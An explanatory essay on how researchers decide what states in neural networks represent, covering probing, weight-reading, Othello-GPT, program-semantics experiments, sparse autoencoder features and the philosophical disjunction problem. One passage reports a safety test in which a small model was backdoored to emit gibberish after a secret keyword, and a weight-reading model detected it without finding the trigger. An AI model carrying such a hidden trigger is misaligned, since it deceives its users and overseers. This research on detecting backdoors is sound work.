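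In a subtler experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she didn't like capitalism. The model saw a few examples of this and then a new text for which she had given no answer. For texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they were still accurate about other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

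These experiments confirm that the method can settle on something other than truth, but they are artificial, since real reviews don't end in random words. More worryingly, contrast-consistent search and the search for the largest difference agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the logical rules contributed little to the original success, and that the method mainly finds whatever difference is most prominent. Burns and colleagues' own figures fit this, since searching for the largest difference alone gave 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 per cent for the full method.

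### More logic, or better luck

We could rule out many properties by requiring the probe to satisfy more of the rules that truth satisfies. For example, the probe for animals outputs "yes" for "Are cats fish and is Oslo in Norway?" because the question mentions an animal, but it outputs "no" for "Is Oslo in Norway?". This breaks the rule that a conjunction is true only if all its parts are true.

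Alice would pass this test if her opinions were consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist, because a model that predicts people's writing has to represent what many different people believe. Those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. Logic also can't determine which of several consistent descriptions is true. Twenty independent yes/no facts can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and each combination describes a possible world in which the laws of logic hold.

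Collin Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few features that resemble truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, since it might include the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, we would need something besides logical form to choose from it.

The other reply is that training doesn't pick a probe at random from all those with a low loss. It favours simple and prominent directions, and truth may well be one of them. The original results support this for ordinary prompts. But prominence depends on the texts, as in the banana case, and on the wording of the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better if the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally, but the theory gives no basis for choosing one prompt over another.

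*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that after the subtraction in step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. We could remove that one too, for instance with separate averages for bananas and sheds. But someone has to decide which differences are distractions, and a person who didn't know what the differences were might remove the one between true and false.

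The method works without labels only in a limited sense. Researchers supply pairs of sentences they know to be contradictory, and they need correct answers to discover that a particular direction tracks the truth.

### Comparing weights with words

We can avoid choosing sentences by looking only at the weights. A language model stores a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At the end of its calculation, it scores each token as a candidate for what comes next by multiplying each number in its final state by the corresponding number in the token's vector and adding the results.

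*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applies this comparison to the weights. Suppose each state consists of two numbers, and the vectors are (2, 0) for "bridge", (1, 1) for "river" and (−1, 2) for "fever". If an internal unit has outgoing weights (3, 1), the scores are 6 for "bridge", 4 for "river" and −1 for "fever". Unless later layers interfere, the unit makes "bridge" and "river" more likely whenever it is active, and we can work this out without giving the model any text.

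To check the method, the researchers ran GPT-2 on some texts and found the most active weight vectors in a layer. The top-scoring words for these vectors matched the top-scoring words for the layer's state "at least to some extent". This is evidence that the words are related to what the weights do.

The outside information is the list of words. Without it, we would learn only that the unit favours, say, tokens 4071 and 212. Even the words don't fully determine what the unit represents. A unit that favours "bridge" and "river" might represent bridges, or it might represent only that one of these words is likely to come next.

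### Layers that multiply

In most networks it is difficult to trace what a layer's weights do, because its units respond to their inputs in complicated ways. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each unit calculates two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. Language models with such layers perform almost as well as those with the usual ones. For any output we choose, we can rewrite the layer's calculation as a sum of squares:

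output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the input and each v is an eigenvector, a pattern of input values. The product v · x measures how well the input matches the pattern, and λ determines how much the match raises or lowers the output. If only a few of the λs are large, a few patterns explain most of what the layer does.

In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the most important patterns looked like digits or parts of them. For example, the first two patterns for the digit 5 detected its top stroke in two different positions. A few patterns for each digit preserved almost all of the network's accuracy, and the top patterns were very similar in networks trained from different starting points.

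Pearce and colleagues also solved another researcher's puzzle, which was to discover the rule a network had learned. The network answered "true" if a picture resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that 1. Earlier solvers had needed the training pictures and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with multiplying layers on the same task, and its most important pattern showed the handwritten 1.

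They found a more complicated mechanism in a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature becomes active after a word like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely, as in a sentence that begins by denying something bad. It needs both a negation, x, and an expectation of negative words, y. Multiplying x by y would have this effect, and we can write the product as two squares:

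xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

If x and y are both 1, the result is 1. If only one is 1, the squares cancel and the result is 0. The real mechanism also has one large positive λ and one large negative λ. These two patterns alone predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues admit they chose this example because it was a good one, but two patterns also predicted most features well in their larger models.

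In the language model, much of the information came from outside the weights. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so both the features and their names depended on real texts. Without features, the method can still find important directions, but it doesn't name them.

Even in the digit network, Pearce and colleagues knew which output stood for 5 and where each pixel belonged in the picture. If someone had shuffled the pixels of every training picture in the same way, a network of this type could have learned the task equally well, but its patterns would have looked like noise until someone put the pixels back in order.

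### Weights as text

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could read a small network's weights as plain text and name what the network had learned to do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with four networks that play simple video games. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

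The prompt supplied part of the interpretation by describing the input as a ten-by-ten grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. A person can see roughly where each kind of object appeared in training from a simple heatmap of the size of the weights leaving each grid square.

Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games of their own. Astra found the layout every time, but mostly missed how the games worked. It recognised Whac-A-Mole from its nine holes, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and took whacking to be something to avoid. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra called this Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, although its description of the movements was almost exact.

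In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) provided less information. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that classify pictures, but not the class names or any way to run the networks. One set of pictures was CIFAR-10, which has four classes of vehicles and six of animals.

| What the network had learned to classify | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer |
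|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | CIFAR-10, with all ten classes right |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a new order | 82% | CIFAR-10, with the wrong classes |
| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 |
| Satellite pictures of land | 99.6% | Photos of animals from CIFAR-10 |

The second row is the most informative. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, but named them by the usual class order, so it identified the car and truck outputs as deer and horses. In its answer for the unmodified network, Claude had written, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

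Claude described one feature in the satellite network as dark green and as favouring output 4. It was right about the green and the output, but the feature didn't respond to darkness. Claude also called output 4 "frog", when it stood for trees. Ahmed concludes that Claude does real arithmetic on the weights and then gets the meanings from its memory of familiar collections. That seems right for these cases, although he tested only one model and usually only once per network. He adds that a reader who traced features through the whole network wouldn't need the order of the outputs, though such a reader would still need to know what a truck looks like.

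One of Goworek and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence that meaning can be recovered. Astra had written the weights of a network that plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Goworek and colleagues gave these weights to Astra and Claude in separate sessions and told them nothing about the game. Both could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network. They worked out that the inputs formed a ten-by-ten grid, and each wrote a program that matched the network's output in every board position. Claude even named the ball, its trail and the paddle.

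This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had in effect translated a short program into weights. But the result supports claim (c), that an informed investigator can recover content from form. Claude had presumably read about Breakout in training and could have recognised the game from the pattern of movements.

A network's function can also be read almost perfectly from its weights when there is no meaning to find. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of small networks from their weights, with ordinary code handling some of the steps. The predictions were 99 per cent accurate for networks the model had never seen. Those networks had learned a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to ten classes, so neither the tokens nor the classes stood for anything.

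In safety tests, too, a reader can notice that something is unusual without finding out what it means. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish after a secret keyword, and asked Astra to tell it from a normal one. Astra was right in all ten runs, but never found the keyword or described the behaviour. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, also found that these abilities are at an early stage.

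### The same numbers about something else

These readers of weights all had some help with the network's inputs or outputs, or with what they might stand for. An argument about training explains why they needed it. A language model never receives words. Another program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a table, and that table isn't among the weights. The argument goes like this:

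1. Training begins with random weights and a long list of token numbers.
2. Each change to the weights depends only on the current weights, the numbers and the rules of training.
3. So if two lists contain the same numbers in the same order, and everything else about the training is the same, the resulting networks will be identical.
4. Two such lists can be about different things.

For example, peg solitaire and Haugeland's game of moving 33 dominoes between baskets are formally the same, so we can give each pair of matching moves the same number. The records of a thousand games of solitaire and a thousand games with dominoes could then contain the same numbers in the same order. A network trained to predict the next move would have the same weights in either case.

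The same could happen with ordinary language. On Yon, the planet where "water" refers to XYZ, people could have written exactly the same texts as we have. A model trained on their texts would be identical to one trained on ours. The subject of a text affects training because people write different things about different subjects, but only through the numbers the model is trained on.

A defender of form could again fall back on narrow content. For the solitaire network, that content would be something like "a position in a game with these rules", which leaves out the pegs and the dominoes.

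The argument doesn't show that the weights are unreadable. Suppose a code-breaker has the weights of a language model but not the table of tokens. She can run the model and produce as many lists of numbers as she likes. How much she can recover depends on what she already knows:

- If she knows nothing about the subject, she can still find out which tokens are common, which can replace one another, and which tend to come next. This gives her a map without names.
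- If she knows arithmetic, she can look for the digits, because few assignments will make the sums come out right. If she also knows the calendar, she can look for twelve tokens that behave like months. February will be the one that hardly ever appears with 30 or 31.
- If she knows that the texts are in English, she can guess that the commonest tokens include "the" and the comma. She could also try to match the model with one whose texts she can read, as the thief did.

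With enough text, she could probably reconstruct most of the table. She would mostly confuse tokens with very similar roles, such as two rare surnames. She would then take the word "water" to refer to H2O, because it does in her own language. If the model came from Yon, she would be wrong, and she could not discover the mistake from the weights.

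## How do researchers decide what a state represents, and how good is the evidence?

Researchers who label a network's states usually have much more to work with than the code-breaker, who had only the weights of a language model. They have the table of tokens, know roughly what the training data was about, and can run the network on any text. Each of their methods uses some of this extra knowledge.

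| Method | What researchers supply besides the network | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Inputs that someone has already labelled with the property | The labels that the activations predict |
| Top-activating examples | A collection of texts or pictures, and a person or language model to look through them | Whatever the reader thinks the strongest examples have in common |
| Intervention | A state to change, and an expectation about the outputs | The label whose predictions come true |
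| Text decoder | Activations paired with descriptions, and a language model that can already write | The decoder's own words |

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that some researchers take pictures in which people have already marked the concepts and find the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. With any of these methods, a label may seem to fit because of what the network has learned or because of what the researchers supplied.

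### Three tests for a representation

Suppose the language model BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it means for BERT's activations to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns each of three conditions that many philosophers place on representation into an experiment.

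- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Researchers train a probe on some inputs and check whether it predicts the property for new ones.
- **Use.** The network uses this information in its task. Researchers reduce the information, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output gets worse in the way they expect.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. Researchers take an input on which the network fails, change the activations so that they indicate the true value, and check whether the output improves.

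In the "waltzes" example, researchers apply the third test by pushing the activations towards "noun". If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, it had originally misrepresented the word.

The intervention has to change the model's output in the way researchers expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers reduce the information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, its output may be worse, but the intervention has affected tense, not number.

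The first condition is very easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the activations of models like BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The reason is clearest when no two sentences produce the same activations, because anyone with the activations could then in principle identify the sentence and work out the property from it.

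*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with the old philosophical idea that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry only true information, so a theory that allows for error needs a looser notion, such as the statistical one that probes measure. The paper concludes that if representing is carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But on the looser notion, a model's activations would represent everything that anyone could work out from its input, which is far too much, so we need something like Harding's second condition.

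That condition is hard to test, because researchers can't see directly how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might read them. An intervention on number should make every plausible probe for number less certain and hardly affect the probes for anything else. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so she offers this as an ideal that real experiments approach. Erasing directions, as Lovering and Pavlick did, falls short of it. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still find the property afterwards, and that the method can damage other properties whose directions overlap with the erased ones.

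Some philosophers would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a test for representations doesn't need to mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its purposes because the paper already requires accuracy and use. This is reasonable advice about experiments, but we can still hold that a state with content must be capable of being wrong, even if we don't test for that separately.

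Harding's reliance on a task matters more for the question of form. Her second and third tests depend on whether the output gets better or worse, which is judged against a task the researcher specifies. In the hallway, the high state of input 1 could pass all three tests for "the door is open". It carries information about the door, the unit uses it, and when the sensor jams, correcting the input improves the output. The same state in an exact copy in the clinic could pass all three for "the patient has a fever". Harding accepts that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate. The tests can show whether a proposed label fits if we already know what the network is supposed to do.

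### A board inside a network

The best-known attempt to find a representation in a network that learned only from sequences of symbols concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board with 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network built like a small language model to continue lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc.

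After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It wasn't just remembering games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then looked for the board state in the network's activations. They wrote a program to work out the position after each move, and used its output to train probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

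| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not along simple directions.

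To find out whether the network used this representation, they intervened on it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to change.
2. They adjusted the activations little by little until the probe reported the changed board.
3. They worked out how many moves would be legal on that board. If there were eight, they took the network's eight most likely moves.
4. They counted each illegal move among these as an error, and each legal move that was missing as another.

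Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. In a further 1,000 cases, the changed board was one that no legal game could reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have memorised what to do on those boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the states the probe had found.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

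In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe for black and white was right about 75 per cent of the time at best, and a nonlinear one 98.7 per cent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

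We can see why the labels make such a difference by comparing ownership with colour.

| Current player | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Current player | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Current player | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Getting the colour from the first two columns requires combining them as in the XOR alarm, which no weighted sum can do. If the network has one direction for ownership and tracks the turn separately, a linear probe will miss the colour, but a nonlinear probe can combine the two. The earlier result was therefore accurate, and Nanda and colleagues say their findings add to those of Li and colleagues without contradicting them.

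They also found a simpler intervention, which was to add the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations without gradual adjustment. This changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11.

The new labels hardly changed the claimed content of the layer as a whole. The network has information about whose turn it is, so ownership and colour give the same board. But the labels did change the claim about a single direction. If a disc stays white for ten moves, a state that meant "white" would stay the same throughout, but the direction Nanda and colleagues found switches at every move, as a state that meant "mine" would. Some parts of the network also attend only to one side's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes. This makes sense because whether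 a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the current player, and their colour doesn't otherwise matter.

The interventions could not have settled whether the direction represents black versus white or "mine" versus "yours". On any given turn, changing a black disc to white also changes "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both labels predict the same new set of legal moves. The evidence for "mine" comes from how the direction behaves from one turn to the next. "Belongs to the current player" fits all the same results and is slightly more accurate, because the network predicts the moves of both sides and doesn't play for either.

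The names of the squares also depend on something outside the network. If we rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game is still legal. We could therefore rename A4 as H5, E6 as D3 and so on across the board, and all the probes and interventions would work as before. A token stands for A4 because of the table the researchers used to record the games.

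The represented board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. They suspect a shortcut, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. But changing the represented board in these later positions still changed the predictions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods. It also has a direction for discs that have just been captured. Subtracting this direction for one such disc left 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the change, which is a real effect but much less precise than the others.

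*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since extended the probing to a number of other language models.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A program can work out an Othello board from the list of moves, so perhaps a probe can too. The network's activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe computes the board. Li and colleagues found that the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, which partly answers this objection. But the probe might have failed there because an untrained network's record of the moves is harder to read.

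The usual precaution is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. In the original version, researchers want to know whether activations represent parts of speech. They give every word a random part of speech, so that "duck" might always count as a preposition, and train a probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Researchers therefore prefer a probe that does well with the real labels and badly with the random ones. Harding interprets this as a way of finding probes that are good stand-ins for the network's later layers, on the assumption that those layers don't work by memorising either.

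Control tasks can't distinguish a probe that reads a representation from one that computes the answer itself by following rules. A probe that computed the Othello board from a list of moves would do well on real boards and badly on random ones, and so would a probe that read the board from the model's internal state. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes an experiment designed to tell these two cases apart.

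### Two meanings for one program

Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 programs that control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each program is six to ten commands long, and the five possible commands make the robot move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. Given new pairs of grids at the end of training, the model wrote a program that turned each first grid into the second 92.4 per cent of the time.

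The training texts never showed where the robot was in the middle of a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict this from the model's activations as it wrote each command, including which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether there was an obstacle ahead. They combined the three accuracies into one score, which rose together with the share of the model's programs that were correct in the second half of training.

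That result fits two hypotheses. The model's activations might represent the robot's position, or they might only record the grids and commands, from which the probe has learned to compute the position. Jin and Rinard call the second the syntactic record hypothesis. They tested it by changing what the commands meant while keeping the programs and activations the same.

| Command | True meaning | Mirrored meaning | Scrambled meaning |
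|---|---|---|---|
| move | go forward | go forward | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | go forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| **"turnRight, move", starting out facing north** | one square east, facing east | one square west, facing west | one square north, facing west |

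They ran every program again with the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions from the old activations. The two hypotheses predict different results:

- If the activations contain only a record, nothing in it connects the word "turnRight" with right any more than with left. A probe has to learn what each command does in either case, so it should do equally well with the altered meanings.
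- If the activations contain the robot's true position, a probe for the true meanings only has to read it. A probe for the altered meanings has to work out a different position from the true one, so it should do worse.

Here are the scores at the end of training for the robot's current position.

| Probe | True meaning | Mirrored meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
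| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The true meanings always did best, including when Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict where the robot had been one or two commands earlier or would be one or two later. They conclude that the probes can't be supplying all of the content.

The scrambled meanings give the larger difference, but they may be a less fair comparison. Four of the five scrambled commands turn the robot, compared with two of the true ones, so the robot's direction under the scrambled meanings is probably harder to follow whatever the activations contain. The final grids also show where the robot ends up under the true meanings, so a simple record of those grids would help a probe find the true positions much more than the scrambled ones.

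The mirrored meanings avoid most of these problems. Unless there are obstacles, the robot's path is a reflection of the true one, so it should be about as hard to follow. The difference between the probe's scores for the true and mirrored meanings is small, between 1.7 and 5.9 points, but it was absent early in training and grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. This is good evidence that the model represents something about the robot beyond the list of commands. However, a good deal of the score could still come from the probe, especially the two-layer network, which scored 76.1 even with the scrambled meanings.

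Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model encodes what it is about to write, but the evidence for this is weaker. For one command ahead, guessing that the robot's state wouldn't change scored 83.9, better than any of their probes. For two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 and the guess scored 75.6.

The experiment separates the content in the model from the content the probe adds, but only once we have decided how to read the grids. If we read every row from right to left and swapped east and west throughout, "turnRight" would turn the robot left, and the mirrored meanings would be the true ones. All the activations and scores would stay the same. The mirrored meanings count as false because Jin and Rinard wrote the grids from left to right.

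### Labels that fit untrained networks

Researchers who label a state from its top examples choose which texts to search for those examples. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a "fever" feature should respond to fevers however people describe them, and should reach its strongest activations only when there is a fever. They call the second requirement specificity. It is hard to check because the result depends on what else the texts contain. If every patient with a cough in the texts also has a fever, a feature for coughs will look like a feature for fevers. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons with this kind of problem, which seemed to mean different things on different datasets.

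Even a label that accurately predicts a feature's activity may provide no evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model label each one.

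To score a label, Heap and colleagues gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked. The language model had to decide whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model they tested, but random weights scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. They also took a trained model and replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the labels depend on the words.

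The labels for the random networks can be accurate. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, and an autoencoder can find a feature that is active at the word "fever" and almost nowhere else. The label "fires at the word 'fever'" correctly describes that feature. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those features were becoming more abstract.

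By Harding's criteria, such a feature passes the test of information but fails the test of use, because a random network isn't doing any task. The score measures only information. This limitation is less of a problem outside language. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words already separate many concepts. "Serendipitous", for example, is a rare word with its own meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, has no token of its own and needn't be rare.

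Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine comparison and measuring how abstract a feature is. They also allow that an autoencoder trained on a random network may accurately represent the little that the network does, which is to preserve the structure of its input.

### Decoders that write the label

A probe can detect only the properties that researchers train it to detect. A more flexible approach is to train a language model to describe another network's activations in words or answer questions about them. Some researchers call these models activation oracles.

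Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case of the worry about powerful probes. Engineers can build a captioning system by taking a trained image network, leaving it unchanged, and training a language model to turn the network's activations into text. We could regard the language model as a very large probe. But it learns to write captions during its own training, so a good caption is weak evidence that the image network represented what the caption mentions.

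The decoder can also draw on knowledge from its own training. Suppose a model's activations contain a record of the words "the capital of Poland", and the decoder reports that the model is thinking of Warsaw. The model may have retrieved the name, or the decoder may have supplied it. Researchers can check by giving the decoder the words without the activations. If it still answers "Warsaw", its description added no information beyond what we could have got from the text.

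A better check would follow Jin and Rinard and create a conflict between what the model learned and what the decoder learned. Researchers could train a model on texts in which the capital of Poland is Kraków, then use a decoder trained on ordinary texts to describe the model's states. If the decoder reports "Kraków" when the prompt doesn't mention the city, the information must have come from the model. If it reports "Warsaw", the description reflects the decoder's own training. A decoder might pass this test for cities but fail it for something like deception, where researchers can't easily create such a conflict.

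### What interventions add

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who argues that any network that becomes good at predicting data from a complicated process will have states that correlate with parts of that process, so the correlation doesn't show that a state is about anything. Like Williams, they require a representation to affect the network's behaviour and help explain the network's success. For instance, when researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model Claude kept returning to the bridge in conversation.

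Interventions answer part of the sceptic's objection. The nonlinear probe for Othello would have been just as accurate if the network had computed the board without using it. But when Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed too, which indicates that it was using that representation. Interventions also expose labels that fit only by accident, since a state that correlates with fevers in one collection of texts may have no effect on what the model writes about fevers.

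To test what a state represents, researchers often replace it with one from another input and assume that the second state is accurate. Harding objects that its accuracy is part of what they are trying to find out, because if the network misread both inputs, they have only replaced one mistake with another. And if researchers use a flexible mapping to translate between states and labels, the mapping itself can do the task, as it did for the random Pythia models.

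Another limit would remain even with better experiments. In the clinic, the high state of input 1 could represent either a fever or a high reading on the thermometer. Suppose a faulty thermometer gives a high reading for a patient who has a cough but no fever. Both inputs are high, so the output is high. If a researcher then forces input 1 low, the output goes low.

If the unit's task is to find patients with a fever and a cough, the intervention improved the output, and by Harding's third test the state had misrepresented the patient as having a fever. If the task is to report what the instruments read, the intervention made the output worse, and the state had correctly represented the thermometer's reading. The intervention and its effects are the same in both cases, so to choose between the two contents we would have to know what the nurse installed the unit to do or, for a trained network,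 what its training selected the state for.

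## How do causal and historical theories assign content to network states?

A causal theorist would choose between the fever and the thermometer reading by looking at what makes input 1 go high, and a historical theorist would look at why the nurse installed the unit. Language models are a more complicated case because most of their states are connected to the world through text. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is a good test case for the theories, since researchers have published a lot about it.

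### Four readings of one feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest autoencoder, the unit with the index number 31164353 was most active at references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They examined it in several ways:

- They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations from 0 (the text is irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). Strong activations scored very well. Weaker ones also occurred at similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere.
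- They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example they showed, no other feature had a higher average activation.
- They gave the model pictures. The feature responded to the bridge in these too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.
- They fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

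The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by the researchers' own scoring, text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature at its median level is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues answer this kind of worry by saying that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They also say that weak activations might occur because activation strength expresses the model's confidence, because the autoencoder separated the features badly, or because the label is slightly wrong.

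One Anthropic article describes the feature as "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", while Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* calls it the concept of the bridge. The feature's content could be the bridge or mentions of it, and there are at least two more candidates. We can separate all four by supposing that the feature is active in each of the following cases and asking whether it is accurate.

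| What the model is reading | "The bridge is there" | "A bridge of that kind is there" | "The text mentions the bridge" | "The words 'golden gate' occur" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Greek report of a traffic jam on the Golden Gate Bridge | accurate | accurate | accurate | inaccurate |
| An English report of a traffic jam on Lisbon's red suspension bridge | inaccurate | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
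| "Me on the Golden Gate Bridge", under a photo that a confused tourist took in Lisbon | inaccurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A gardener's account of painting "our golden gate" | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate | accurate |

The Greek sentences and the pictures count heavily against the last column. The experiments don't choose among the other three.

### Information and the disjunction problem

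In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to explain meaning by the information a state carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a later version of his definition, in which a state of type R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C, given R, is 1, as long as certain background conditions are in place.

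To apply this to the feature, we have to decide what counts as R. Suppose it is active at 1,000 words in a collection of texts:

| Activation | Words | Words in passages about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 300 | 90 |
| Weak | 600 | 6 |
| Any | 1,000 | 196 |

If R is strong activation, the probability that the passage is about the bridge is 1. If R is any activation, the probability is 0.196, so the feature doesn't indicate the bridge. The definition doesn't specify where to put the cut-off.

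Even strong activation indicates too many things to single out one content. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about a bridge, about something in California and about something that people built. If strong activation gives the first a probability of 1, it gives the others a probability of 1 too.

A state also can't indicate something that isn't so, which means the definition doesn't allow for error. Suppose we relax it to say that the feature means whatever causes it. Passages about the bridge in Lisbon cause it too, so it means "the Golden Gate Bridge or one like it", and activating on those passages is no longer an error. Every apparent mistake adds another item to the content. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984.

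*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, explains why the problem matters to interpretability researchers. Suppose a network has a state that activates on pictures of horses and sometimes on a picture of a cow at night. Researchers who look only at correlations will probably conclude that the state has a mixed meaning. But it might mean "horse", and the network might have mistaken the cow for one. The bridge feature's weak activations could likewise reflect part of its meaning or be mistakes by the network.

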